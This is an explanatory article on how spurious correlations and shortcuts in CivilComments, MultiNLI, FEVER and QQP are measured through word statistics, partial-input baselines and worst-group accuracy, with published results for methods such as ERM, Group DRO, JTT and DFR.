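# Measuring shortcut reliance on natural text datasets: CivilComments, MultiNLI, FEVER and QQP

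## The four datasets and the idea of group accuracy

A text classifier is a program that assigns one label from a fixed list to a piece of text, after training on examples that people have labelled. It can output the right label for the wrong reason. Suppose the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A classifier that outputs "follows" whenever every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first will be right about "The doctor mentioned the manager who ran" and "The doctor mentioned the manager", even though it ignores grammar. It will also output "follows" for "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists", which is wrong because it was the actors who saw the tourists. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) uses both pairs as illustrations.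 If nearly all test pairs resemble the one about the doctor, a classifier that only matches words will score about as well as one that understands the sentences.

The overlap in words is a *shortcut*, a feature of the input that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. The statistical association between the feature and the label is a *spurious correlation*. It is a property of the dataset, so anyone can find it by counting, without a model. Finding out whether a particular classifier relies on the shortcut requires testing that classifier.

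In the usual test, researchers record whether each example contains the suspected shortcut. This value is the example's *attribute*, such as "contains a negation word". Examples that share a label and an attribute value form a *group*, so three labels and a yes-or-no attribute make six groups. An example is *aligned* if the shortcut points to its correct label and *conflicting* if it points to a wrong one. The doctor pair is aligned, and the pair about the actors is conflicting.

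### The datasets

**CivilComments** consists of reader comments on news articles, and the task is to say whether a comment is toxic. The comments date from 2015 to 2017 and come from independent and international news sites, according to *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), which reused some of them. The company behind the commenting platform made about 1.8 million comments public when it closed in 2017. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), ten annotators judged the toxicity of each comment, and some comments had more than a hundred annotators. Annotators also tagged about 450,000 comments for the identities they mention. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), by Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, introduced the collection for research on bias.

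Most of the group results on CivilComments use a version from *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of datasets whose test data differ from the training data in a known way. That version has about 450,000 comments, according to *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), and its training and test comments come from different articles. It records which of eight identities a comment mentions: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. The attribute does not depend on the author's own identity. Mentions of these identities are correlated with the toxic label, so a model that relies on this shortcut may label harmless comments such as "As a Christian, I will not be patronizing any of those businesses" as toxic.

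**MultiNLI** is a dataset for natural language inference, the task in the opening example. Given a premise and a hypothesis, the classifier must choose between entailment (the hypothesis follows), contradiction and neutral. The premises come from ten genres of written and spoken English, only five of which appear in the training data. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) reproduces the instructions to the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. Each worker read a line of text and wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Because workers knew the label before they wrote the sentence, any habit people have when writing false sentences could become a clue to the label. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017), the report on a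 competition that used the dataset, gives the size of the training set as 393,000 pairs, split equally among the three labels. Two well-known shortcuts are negation words in the hypothesis, which go with contradiction, and high word overlap between the sentences, which goes with entailment.

**FEVER** is a fact-verification dataset. The full task is to retrieve documents related to a claim, find sentences in them that serve as evidence, and label the claim SUPPORTS, REFUTES or NOT ENOUGH INFO. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi, 2022) studies only the labelling step, with the evidence supplied. Its version of the dataset has 178,059 training examples and 11,710 test examples. Of the training claims that contain a negation word, 86.3% are labelled REFUTES. One exception is "Luis Fonsi does not go by his given name on stage", which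 the evidence supports.

**QQP** (Quora Question Pairs) contains pairs of questions from the question-and-answer site Quora, labeled as duplicates if they ask the same thing. The training set that Tu and colleagues use has 364,000 pairs. Few pairs in the data share most of their words but differ in meaning, so high word overlap predicts the "duplicate" label. A classifier that ignores word order can still correctly label "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?" as duplicates, but it makes a mistake when it gives the same label to "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?".

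Researchers have to decide what counts as an identity mention, a negation or an overlap. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, marked a MultiNLI hypothesis as negated if it contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Chen and colleagues used a list of seventeen words for both FEVER and MultiNLI, including "not", "neither", "only" and forms of "refuse" and "fail". The claim about Luis Fonsi counts as negated only under the longer list. Accuracy on "neutral with negation" in MultiNLI can therefore refer to different sets of sentences in different papers. Word overlap leaves even more to the experimenter, who also has to choose a cut-off because overlap comes in degrees.

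### Accuracy per group, and two gaps

Take a test set of $n$ examples, where example $i$ has text $x_i$ and right label $y_i$, and let $f$ be the classifier. If group $g$ has $n_g$ examples, the accuracy on that group is

$$\mathrm{acc}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an error. *Average accuracy* is the share of all test examples that the classifier gets right. When every example belongs to exactly one group, it equals the sum of the group accuracies weighted by group share:

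$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{avg}} = \sum_g p_g\,\mathrm{acc}_g, \qquad p_g = \frac{n_g}{n}$$

*Worst-group accuracy*, or WGA, is the lowest of them:

$$\mathrm{WGA} = \min_g \mathrm{acc}_g$$

Some papers report an error rate instead of worst-group accuracy (WGA). *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) defines worst-group error as the highest error rate in any group, which equals one minus WGA.

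Two differences go by the name of "gap". The *group gap* is average accuracy minus WGA. The other is accuracy on aligned examples minus accuracy on conflicting ones:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{avg}} - \mathrm{WGA} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{aligned}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{conflicting}}$$

A hypothetical example shows how average accuracy and WGA can differ. Suppose 95% of a test set is aligned and 5% is conflicting, and a classifier gets 94% of the aligned examples and 50% of the conflicting ones right. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 94 + 0.05 × 50 = 91.8%, which looks good, but its WGA is 50%. If the classifier is then improved to get 70% of the conflicting examples right, WGA rises to 70%, while the average rises only one point, to 92.8%. A reader who looked only at the average would mistake the improvement for noise.

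Before the repair, the group gap is 41.8 points and the aligned-minus-conflicting gap is 44. When there are only these two groups and the classifier does worse on the conflicting one, the group gap equals the aligned-minus-conflicting gap times the aligned share of the test set (0.95 × 44 = 41.8). The group gap therefore depends on the make-up of the test set. On a test set that is half aligned and half conflicting, the same classifier's average accuracy falls to 72% and its group gap to 22 points, while its aligned-minus-conflicting gap stays at 44.

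The make-up of test sets has affected how papers report average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues also use an image dataset, Waterbirds, whose test set they balanced so that the rare groups would be large enough to measure. A plain average over that test set would not reflect the skewed data the model trained on, so they weight each group's accuracy by its share of the *training* data. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) does the same. The weighting should hardly matter on MultiNLI, because Sagawa and colleagues split that dataset at random and each group's share is nearly the same in the training and test sets.

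The weighted-sum formula does not apply to CivilComments. *WILDS* defines sixteen groups by pairing each of eight identities with a toxic or non-toxic label. These groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities, and they leave out comments that mention none of the eight. Average accuracy is the share of all comments classified correctly, and WGA is the lowest accuracy among the sixteen groups.

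Accuracy estimates are also noisier for small groups. The standard error of a group accuracy is roughly $\sqrt{\mathrm{acc}_g(1-\mathrm{acc}_g)/n_g}$. If the invented test set has 1,000 examples, the conflicting group has 50, and its 50% accuracy has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Taking the minimum across groups makes this worse, because it tends to select an estimate that came out low by chance. For this reason, Sagawa and colleagues replaced MultiNLI's standard split, which uses about 90% of the pairs for training, with one that uses 50% for training, 20% for validation (used to choose settings) and 30% for testing.

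A classifier can have a low WGA without using the shortcut. All examples in a group have the same correct label, so group accuracy measures how often the classifier predicts that label when the attribute has a given value. About 8% of the comments in the full CivilComments release are toxic, so a program that labels every comment non-toxic would have an average accuracy of about 92% and an accuracy of 0% on every toxic group, even though it ignores the text, including any identity terms. A more informative test compares groups that have the same label but different attribute values, such as non-toxic comments that mention an identity and non-toxic comments that do not. Even then, accuracy may differ because the sentences in one group are harder or their labels less reliable.

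### The training methods in the published results

Papers mostly report group accuracies for four training methods. Researchers usually start with BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of general text, and use each method to train it further on the dataset.

*Standard training*, or ERM (empirical risk minimisation), finds the model parameters with the lowest average loss over all training examples. The loss is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the right label. A group with 1% of the examples has 1% of the weight in that average. ERM needs no group labels, but experimenters sometimes use them to choose among ERM models. For example, Liu and colleagues chose the settings of every method they compared, including ERM, by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

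*Group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, minimises the highest average loss among the groups. It requires a group label for every training example. At first it gave them almost no benefit, because a large network can fit its training data nearly perfectly, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves no worst group to improve. It helped once they kept the network from fitting so closely. For BERT on MultiNLI, stopping training early worked, but penalising large weights did not. Group DRO also assumes that groups do not overlap, so for CivilComments Liu and colleagues trained it on four groups (any identity mentioned or none, toxic or not) and evaluated it on the sixteen overlapping ones.

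*JTT* ("Just Train Twice"), by Liu and colleagues, is a method for training data without group labels. It trains a first model with ERM for a limited time, collects the training examples that this model gets wrong, and trains a second model on data in which those examples are repeated several times. The hope is that the first model's errors come largely from the conflicting groups. JTT still needs group labels on the validation data to choose the length of the first training run and the number of repetitions. WGA fell sharply on the two image datasets where Liu and colleagues tuned by average accuracy instead.

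*DFR* (deep feature reweighting) takes a trained ERM model and replaces its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a label. It fits the new layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Kirichenko and colleagues, who introduced the method, argue that an ERM network has usually learned the features the task requires but gives the shortcut too much weight in the last layer. In their main experiments, the balanced set comes from the validation data, so DFR needs group labels for that data but not for the training data. DFR uses these labels to fit parameters, whereas JTT uses them only to choose settings.

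All three alternatives to ERM therefore require someone to name the shortcut in advance, a limitation that Liu and colleagues acknowledge for their own method.

The shortcuts in CivilComments, MultiNLI, FEVER and QQP are *natural shortcuts*, meaning that they arose from how people wrote, collected or labelled the data. Nobody chose the rate at which negation goes with REFUTES in FEVER, for example, so it has to be counted. Sagawa and colleagues constructed the shortcut in Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, with 95% of the waterbirds in the training set on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The text equivalent is a *constructed marker*, which is a token, style or phrase that experimenters insert so that it goes with the label at a rate they choose. For instance, they might add a stray word to the end of 95% of the toxic comments and 5%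 of the others.

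## Evidence in the data: word counts and classifiers given half the input

Researchers start looking for natural shortcuts in a corpus by computing $p(l \mid w)$, the share of occurrences of a word or phrase $w$ that are in examples labelled $l$. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the FEVER training set are in claims labelled REFUTES.

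### Three ways to score a phrase

Whether 83% is high depends on how common the label is. REFUTES covers 29,775 of the 145,449 claims in the original training set, or 20.5%. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) compares the two shares:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,l) = \log\frac{p(w,l)}{p(w)\,p(l)} = \log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

Pointwise mutual information is zero when the phrase and the label are independent, and positive when they occur together more often than they would by chance. For "did not" it is ln(0.83/0.205), or about 1.40.

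PMI takes no account of how often the phrase occurs. A word that appears once in the whole corpus, in a REFUTES claim, gets the highest PMI possible for that label. Researchers have patched this in various ways. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, added 100 to every count, which pulls the scores of rare words towards zero. Schuster and colleagues used *local mutual information* (LMI), which multiplies PMI by the joint frequency of phrase and label:

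$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\,\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

Here $p(w,l)$ is the number of times the phrase occurs with the label, divided by the number of phrases in the corpus. LMI gives a ranking, but it does not tell anyone whether an association could be an accident. For that, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a standard test for a proportion. If the phrase occurs $n$ times, $\hat p$ is the observed share with the label, and $p_0$ is the share expected without any association, then

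$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

The result is the distance between the observed and expected shares, in standard errors.

Schuster and colleagues report shares and LMI values instead of raw counts, so $n$ for "did not" has to be an estimate. The LMI is 0.001478. Dividing by the PMI of 1.40 gives a joint frequency of 0.00106. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, the paper that introduced the dataset, put the average claim at 9.4 words, which makes about 8.4 two-word phrases per claim and 1.2 million in the training set. "Did not" would then occur about 1,290 times in REFUTES claims and 1,550 times overall, so

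$$z \approx \frac{0.83-0.205}{\sqrt{0.205\times 0.795/1550}} \approx 61$$

The estimate assumes natural logarithms and a count that includes every word. Even a large error in it would not change the conclusion, because $z$ would still be about 19 with a tenth as many occurrences. The same calculation for three more phrases shows how the scores differ.

| Phrase | Share in REFUTES claims | PMI | LMI (millionths) | Estimated $n$ | Estimated $z$ |
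|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 83% | 1.40 | 1,478 | 1,550 | 61 |
| yet to | 90% | 1.48 | 721 | 650 | 44 |
| to be | 50% | 0.89 | 438 | 1,200 | 25 |
| unable to | 88% | 1.46 | 369 | 350 | 31 |

"Yet to" has a higher PMI than "did not" but is much rarer, so its LMI and $z$ are lower. "To be" has a higher LMI than "unable to" only because it is more common.

The value of $z$ also depends on $p_0$. Gardner and colleagues set $p_0$ to one divided by the number of labels, which is reasonable when the labels are equally common. But 55% of FEVER's training claims are labelled SUPPORTS, so with $p_0$ at one third, a word with no connection to any label would look like a cue for SUPPORTS. This setting also lowers $z$ for "did not" to about 42.

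None of these scores can distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate part of the task, so someone still has to decide which associations are illegitimate. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) ranked single words on CivilComments by PMI. The top ten were all insults, and none named any of the eight identities that *WILDS* records. Insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic, so few people would call them shortcuts. *UNMASK* also had a language model propose patterns and then tested them statistically. Six of the ten patterns that passed contained identity words.

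### Classifiers that never see the premise or the evidence

A single phrase covers few examples. To measure how well all the cues in one part of the input together predict the label, researchers train a *partial-input baseline*, a classifier that receives only that part. In natural language inference it gets the hypothesis without the premise, and in fact verification it gets the claim without the evidence. Such a classifier cannot do the task as defined. If it still beats the *majority baseline*, the accuracy of always giving the most common label, that part of the input carries information about the label.

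Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases. In concurrent work, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) adapted InferSent, a neural network that reads the words in order. Both groups trained their models on MultiNLI hypotheses alone. For FEVER, Schuster and colleagues trained BERT on claims alone, and *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) did the same with RoBERTa, a later model of the same family. In the results below, "matched" test data come from the genres in the MultiNLI training set and "mismatched" data come from other genres.

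| Test data | Source | Majority baseline | Partial input | Full input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI matched | Gururangan and colleagues | 35.4% | 53.9% | 77.0% |
| MultiNLI mismatched | Gururangan and colleagues | 35.2% | 52.3% | 76.5% |
| MultiNLI matched | Poliak and colleagues | 35.5% | 55.5% | 80.6% |
| MultiNLI mismatched | Poliak and colleagues | 35.2% | 55.2% | 83.2% |
| FEVER | Schuster and colleagues | 33.3% | 61.7% | 69.7% |
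| FEVER | *Elastic weight consolidation* | 33.3% | 61.5% | 88.9% |

For MultiNLI, the full-input figures from Gururangan and colleagues are the best of three models they retrained, while those from Poliak and colleagues are the best published test scores they could cite. Researchers still use partial-input baselines. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), for example, trains a newer model, ELECTRA, on hypotheses alone.

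Gururangan and colleagues concluded that cues in the hypothesis are enough to classify more than half of MultiNLI correctly. That count is generous, since always giving the same answer gets 35% right. If the classifier correctly identifies the label from a cue on some share of the examples and does no better than the majority baseline on the rest, an accuracy of 53.9% implies a share of about 29%. For the claim-only BERT on FEVER, the share is about 43%. These figures are rough, and a better partial-input classifier might find more, but they more fairly indicate how much the cues contribute.

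The FEVER rows also show that the gap between claim-only and full-input scores depends heavily on the full-input model. Schuster and colleagues found that their claim-only BERT was only eight points behind NSMN, then a leading system for FEVER. When both models are RoBERTa, the gap is 27 points. The claim-only score hardly changed between the two papers, but the score with evidence rose substantially. The small gap in 2019 was therefore partly due to NSMN's poor use of the evidence.

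Part of a claim-only score could come from knowledge of the world. A classifier might reject a claim because it has learned facts about the person named, and BERT's general training included Wikipedia, the source of FEVER's claims. Schuster and colleagues checked this with InferSent. The claim-only version reached 57.3% when it started from word vectors learned on a large body of text, and 54.1% when it started from random vectors, which hold no prior knowledge. Most of the advantage over 33.3% must therefore come from patterns in the FEVER claims.

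Gururangan and colleagues also used their baseline to split the test examples into "easy" ones, whose hypotheses fastText had classified correctly, and "hard" ones, whose hypotheses it had misclassified. Their best full-input model got 87.6% of the easy matched examples right and 64.1% of the hard ones. They took this as evidence that such models rely heavily on the cues. The gap is some evidence of that, but the examples fastText gets right may be easier for other reasons too, and a model that followed only the cues would score well below 64.1% on the hard examples.

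A partial-input baseline also misses any shortcut that involves both halves of the input, such as word overlap between premise and hypothesis or between the two questions in a QQP pair. Overlap has to be counted on whole pairs. In SNLI, an older inference dataset with image captions as premises, Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. They report similar trends for MultiNLI. CivilComments has a single text per example, so a partial-input baseline can't be run on it.

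### Where the cues came from

The MultiNLI cues fit the way crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers, who had to write the same three kinds of sentence repeatedly, settled on quick methods. For a false sentence, they could negate something, which would explain why "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" point to contradiction. For a true sentence, they could delete words from the premise, which produces high overlap, or replace a specific word with a general one. For a merely possible sentence, they could add a reason or purpose that the premise did not mention. The instructions may have encouraged these methods. In the SNLI guidelines, the sample answer for "Two dogs are running through a field" replaces the dogs with "animals" and the field with "outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became strong cues for entailment in that dataset.

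Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only classifier on ten inference datasets. Its largest relative gains over the majority baseline were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two for which people were asked to write the hypotheses. On three of the five datasets in which people only judged existing pairs, the classifier gave the most common label every time. One exception to the pattern was a dataset that researchers had generated automatically from older annotations. The classifier beat the majority baseline there by 21 points, partly because whether something was sentient could be predicted from words such as "experts" or "campaign" alone.

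FEVER's writers started with a true claim drawn from a Wikipedia sentence, then rephrased it, negated it, made it more specific or more general, or substituted something similar or dissimilar. They did not choose a label for the result, which annotators labelled in a separate step. Negation still became a cue for REFUTES, because negating a true claim usually makes it false. For "Barack Obama toured the UK", the guidelines offered "Obama has never been to the UK before" as a negation. In trials, Thorne and colleagues found that most annotators struggled to do more than add "not", so they changed the interface to highlight the word and discourage its use. Schuster and colleagues later found that the phrases most strongly associated with REFUTES included "yet to", "refused to", "failed to" and "unable to" as well as "did not". Perhaps some writers avoided the highlighted word by using other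 stock negations.

Later fact-verification datasets suggest that FEVER's claim-only shortcut was avoidable. In *FEVEROUS* (2021), a successor to FEVER, a claim-only classifier reached 58% against a majority baseline of 56%. *AmbiFC* (2021) derived its claims from questions people had asked out of a real need for information. A claim-only BERT choosing between supported and refuted scored 71.7% on it, against a majority baseline of 68.6%. *HoVer* (2020) used a language model to choose the replacement words for some altered claims, because human annotators kept drawing on a small, fixed vocabulary.

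Commenters did not write the CivilComments texts for a dataset, so the identity cue must have another origin. It most likely arises because people who attack a group usually name it, while ordinary comments have no particular reason to mention one. Annotators may add to the effect, and Gardner and colleagues list racial bias in abusive-language datasets among the human biases that distort data. Quora's users did not write for a dataset either. Two people who word a question almost identically usually want the same answer, so pairs like the one about smart and dumb dogs are rare unless someone looks for them. The strength of the overlap cue in QQP therefore depends on which non-duplicate questions Quora chose to pair.

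### Whether a single word should ever predict the label

Deciding which associations are spurious has so far relied on judgement. Gardner and colleagues propose a much stricter rule, that in a language-understanding task *every* correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. They define a *competency problem* as a task in which no feature is informative by itself, so that with $K$ labels $p(l \mid w) = 1/K$ for every word. In film reviews, for example, "amazing" is more common in positive reviews, and they accept that a system built only to sort reviews should use that fact. But a competent reader knows that "amazing" can follow a "not" or be sarcastic, and works out the meaning from how the words combine. Testing for that ability requires data in which the word alone does not help predict the label.

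People rarely produce such data. To see why, Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer who draws examples from a perfectly balanced source with two labels. Whenever a certain word turns up with the negative label, the writer discards the example with probability $r$ and draws again. Before any discarding, the two labels are equally common among examples with the word. Afterwards, all the positive ones remain but only a fraction $1-r$ of the negative ones, so the share of positives is

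$$p(\text{positive} \mid w) = \frac{1}{1+(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

This share is one half with no bias and approaches 1 as $r$ does. More data from the same writer won't bring it back to one half, but will strengthen the statistical evidence of bias, since the expected $z$ is $\sqrt{n}\,r/(2-r)$. If the writer discards one in ten ($r = 0.1$), the share is 52.6%. The expected $z$ is then about 1.7 at 1,000 occurrences, too small to stand out among thousands of words, and about 5.3 at 10,000. When Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI at once, they used a strict correction for multiple tests, which put the threshold at roughly 5. Any constant bias, however slight, will exceed that threshold in a large enough dataset.

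Many SNLI words crossed that threshold, including some that don't look like cues. "For" and "to" had the highest $z$ for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment. To see whether such associations affect a trained model, Gardner and colleagues gave an SNLI classifier one-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest. On average, the classifier gave the label a higher probability for the high-$z$ words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They warn that one-word inputs are very unnatural and that the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

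If all such correlations are spurious, an obvious remedy is to *balance* the data by adding, removing or reweighting examples until the words no longer predict the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that this cannot fully work. In one example, a training set has four texts, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced by Gardner and colleagues' definition. A model can still memorise that "very good" is positive, and it will then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing two-word phrases as well would prevent this, but it would also remove the only information in the four texts. The same problem arises with phrases of any length, and a corpus balanced for every combination of words contains nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky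 leave open whether some intermediate degree of balance removes the shortcuts and still leaves the task learnable.

Their doubts have some practical support. Schuster and colleagues reweighted the FEVER training claims so that REFUTES claims carried 35% of the weight on "did not", down from 83%. BERT's accuracy then rose by only 3.3 points on their Symmetric Test Set, in which the claim alone does not reveal the label. Deleting examples can also backfire. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" makes the word a cue for the other two labels.

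Schwartz and Stanovsky also think complete balance would be undesirable. Text leaves much unstated, so readers need default assumptions, for example that people are happy to receive a gift. A model trained on data without such regularities would have no defaults to use when the context gives little information. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather train models on richer contexts, including negation and sarcasm, and let them abstain when the text does not determine the answer.

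This is a good argument about language in general, but it does little to justify relying on the best-known cues in these four datasets. Claims containing "did not" are not usually false outside FEVER, so the cue does not reflect a default about the world. FEVER also supplies the evidence, and its annotators had instructions to set their own knowledge aside. Remembered facts may also be out of date. Schuster and colleagues note that "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was true until July 2019. The two sides largely agree about identity terms in toxic comments, since Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social biases and accept that one should try to keep models from learning those correlations.

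Both sides are arguing about what a dataset makes available to a classifier, which may differ from what the classifier uses. The claim-only BERT never saw the evidence, so we can't tell from its score of 61.7% how much a BERT that also receives the evidence would rely on "did not". A classifier may also ignore a pattern that is strongly associated with a label. In MultiNLI, the odds of contradiction are ten times higher when the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", but Ravuru and Srivastava found that neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on this pattern.

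## Group accuracy on CivilComments

In CivilComments, annotators' votes determine both the toxicity label and the identity attribute. Borkan and colleagues had crowd workers rate each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic", where toxic meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. For identities, workers answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by choosing from a list. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, the data record each result as the fraction of annotators who chose that answer. *WILDS* converts these fractions to a yes or no by majority vote, so a comment that 40% of annotators found toxic gets the same non-toxic label as one that no annotator found toxic.

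The original list of identities was longer than the eight in *WILDS*. It had separate options for homosexual, bisexual and transgender people, whom *WILDS* groups under "LGBTQ", and for several kinds of disability, which none of the eight covers. Borkan and colleagues used earlier models to select some of the comments for identity tagging, so that workers would often see mentions of identities. The tagged subset is therefore not a random sample of the site. About 11.3% of the *WILDS* training comments are toxic, compared with 8% of the full release.

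### How strong the identity cue is

The 269,038 training comments divide as follows.

| | No identity mentioned | Identity mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 148,186 | 90,337 |
| Toxic | 12,731 | 17,784 |
| Share toxic | 7.9% | 16.4% |

Comments that mention a demographic identity are toxic twice as often as those that don't, but five out of six of them are still non-toxic. An identity mention is therefore a much weaker cue than negation is in FEVER. Labelling every comment that mentions an identity toxic, and every other comment non-toxic, would be correct for 61.7% of the training set. Labelling every comment non-toxic would be correct for 88.7%.

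A sensible classifier would therefore never label a comment toxic because of a mention alone, but a mention can still change the label when the rest of the text is ambiguous. The odds of toxicity are 17,784 to 90,337 with a mention and 12,731 to 148,186 without one, a ratio of about 2.3. If a classifier multiplies its odds by 2.3 whenever it detects an identity, a comment that would otherwise get a 35% chance of being toxic gets 55%, and its label flips. A comment at 5% rises only to about 11% and keeps its label. Reliance on this shortcut should mostly show up as false alarms on harmless comments that already look somewhat hostile.

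### Sixteen cells or four groups

The four counts above assign every comment to exactly one group. The standard *WILDS* evaluation uses sixteen overlapping cells, so a toxic comment about Black women counts in both the "Black, toxic" and the "female, toxic" cell. Because of this overlap, the eight toxic cells add up to 26,031 in the training counts from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), although only 17,784 toxic comments mention an identity.

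The two partitions also cover different comments. If the shortcut is "an identity means toxic", both harmless comments that mention an identity and toxic comments that mention none conflict with it. The four-group version measures both kinds. The sixteen cells contain only the first kind, because they leave out every comment that mentions no identity.

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) on the four-group partition can't be compared with WGA on the sixteen-cell partition, even for the same classifier. One of the *WILDS* models gets between 69.2% and 79.6% on the eight toxic cells, with a mean of about 75% when the cells are weighted by their size in the training set. A four-group evaluation would merge these cells into one group with an accuracy near 75%, while the sixteen-cell evaluation reports the lowest cell accuracy, 69.2%. The four-group WGA could still be below 75% if the model did badly on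 toxic comments that mention no identity, but the two scores would then measure accuracy on different comments.

Adding groups to the original sixteen can lower WGA but not raise it, because WGA is the minimum accuracy over all groups. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) added a group for every pair of identities with each label, such as non-toxic comments that mention both women and Black people. This brought the total to 72, and the WGA of every method fell. A third scheme, in *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024), again has four groups but defines them by whether a comment mentions Black identity. A WGA for CivilComments is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which partition was used.

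### Published scores

*WILDS* provided the first widely used scores, using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Most later papers use BERT itself. The table also includes two recent sets of results, one from Jo and colleagues and one from Ye, Zheng and Zhang's *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025).

| Source | Method | Average accuracy | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
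| *WILDS* | ERM | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| *WILDS* | ERM with the two labels balanced | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| *WILDS* | Group DRO on the two labels | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Ye and colleagues | ERM | 92.6% | 57.4% |
| Ye and colleagues | JTT | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| Ye and colleagues | DFR | 87.5% | 81.8% |
| Ye and colleagues | Evidential Alignment | 87.1% | 80.2% |
| Jo and colleagues | ERM | 92.1% | 58.6% |
| Jo and colleagues | Group DRO | 89.9% | 69.0% |
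| Jo and colleagues | DFR | 92.0% | 58.0% |
| Jo and colleagues | POTER | 89.9% | 71.0% |
| Jo and colleagues | LEIA | 90.9% | 72.9% |

Ye and colleagues' Evidential Alignment refits the last layer with extra weight on errors the model is uncertain about. Jo and colleagues' POTER gives more weight to training comments that resemble a reference set of conflicting examples. LEIA looks for the part of the model's internal representation where errors concentrate and corrects the outputs there. Jo and colleagues took most of their baseline figures from the original papers, which used different training set-ups, so a difference of a point or two between rows means little.

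The ERM rows agree well, at about 92% average accuracy and 56% to 59% WGA, but DFR scores 58.0% in the table by Jo and colleagues and 81.8% in the one by Ye and colleagues. Part of the difference may come from the data used to refit the last layer, since Jo and colleagues use training examples and Ye and colleagues use half of the validation set. The partition probably differs too. In the table by Ye and colleagues, the methods with access to group labels fall into two clusters, one at about 69% (JTT and two others) and one between 79% and 82% (DFR and two others). The JTT figure is a sixteen-cell score, because Liu and colleagues evaluated their method on the sixteen cells. The best sixteen-cell score that Jo and colleagues list a year later is only 72.9%, so the higher cluster looks like four-group results in the same column, although the table doesn't label the partition. That column is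 therefore not good evidence that DFR beats JTT by twelve points.

Even within one partition, WGA on CivilComments is noisy. The smallest cell, toxic comments about other religions, has 162 comments in the validation set, so an accuracy near 57% on that cell has a standard error of about 4 points. The ERM models in *WILDS* had a WGA of 50.5% on the validation set and 56.0% on the test set, even though the two sets come from the same distribution. The test WGA had a standard deviation of 3.6 points over five training runs that differed only in random initialization and data order.

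### The worst cell is a toxic one

*WILDS* treats a WGA that is high relative to average accuracy as a sign that a model does not associate identities with toxicity, which is a reasonable inference. People usually want to make the reverse inference, that a model with a low WGA relies on identities, but whether this holds depends on which cell has the lowest accuracy.

*WILDS* singles out only one cell for ERM, toxic comments about other religions, where accuracy was 57.4%. That is at most 1.4 points above the cell with the lowest average accuracy, because the reported WGA of 56.0% averages the lowest cell of each run, and no single cell can average less than that. *WILDS* also notes that ERM did worse on toxic comments than on non-toxic ones overall.

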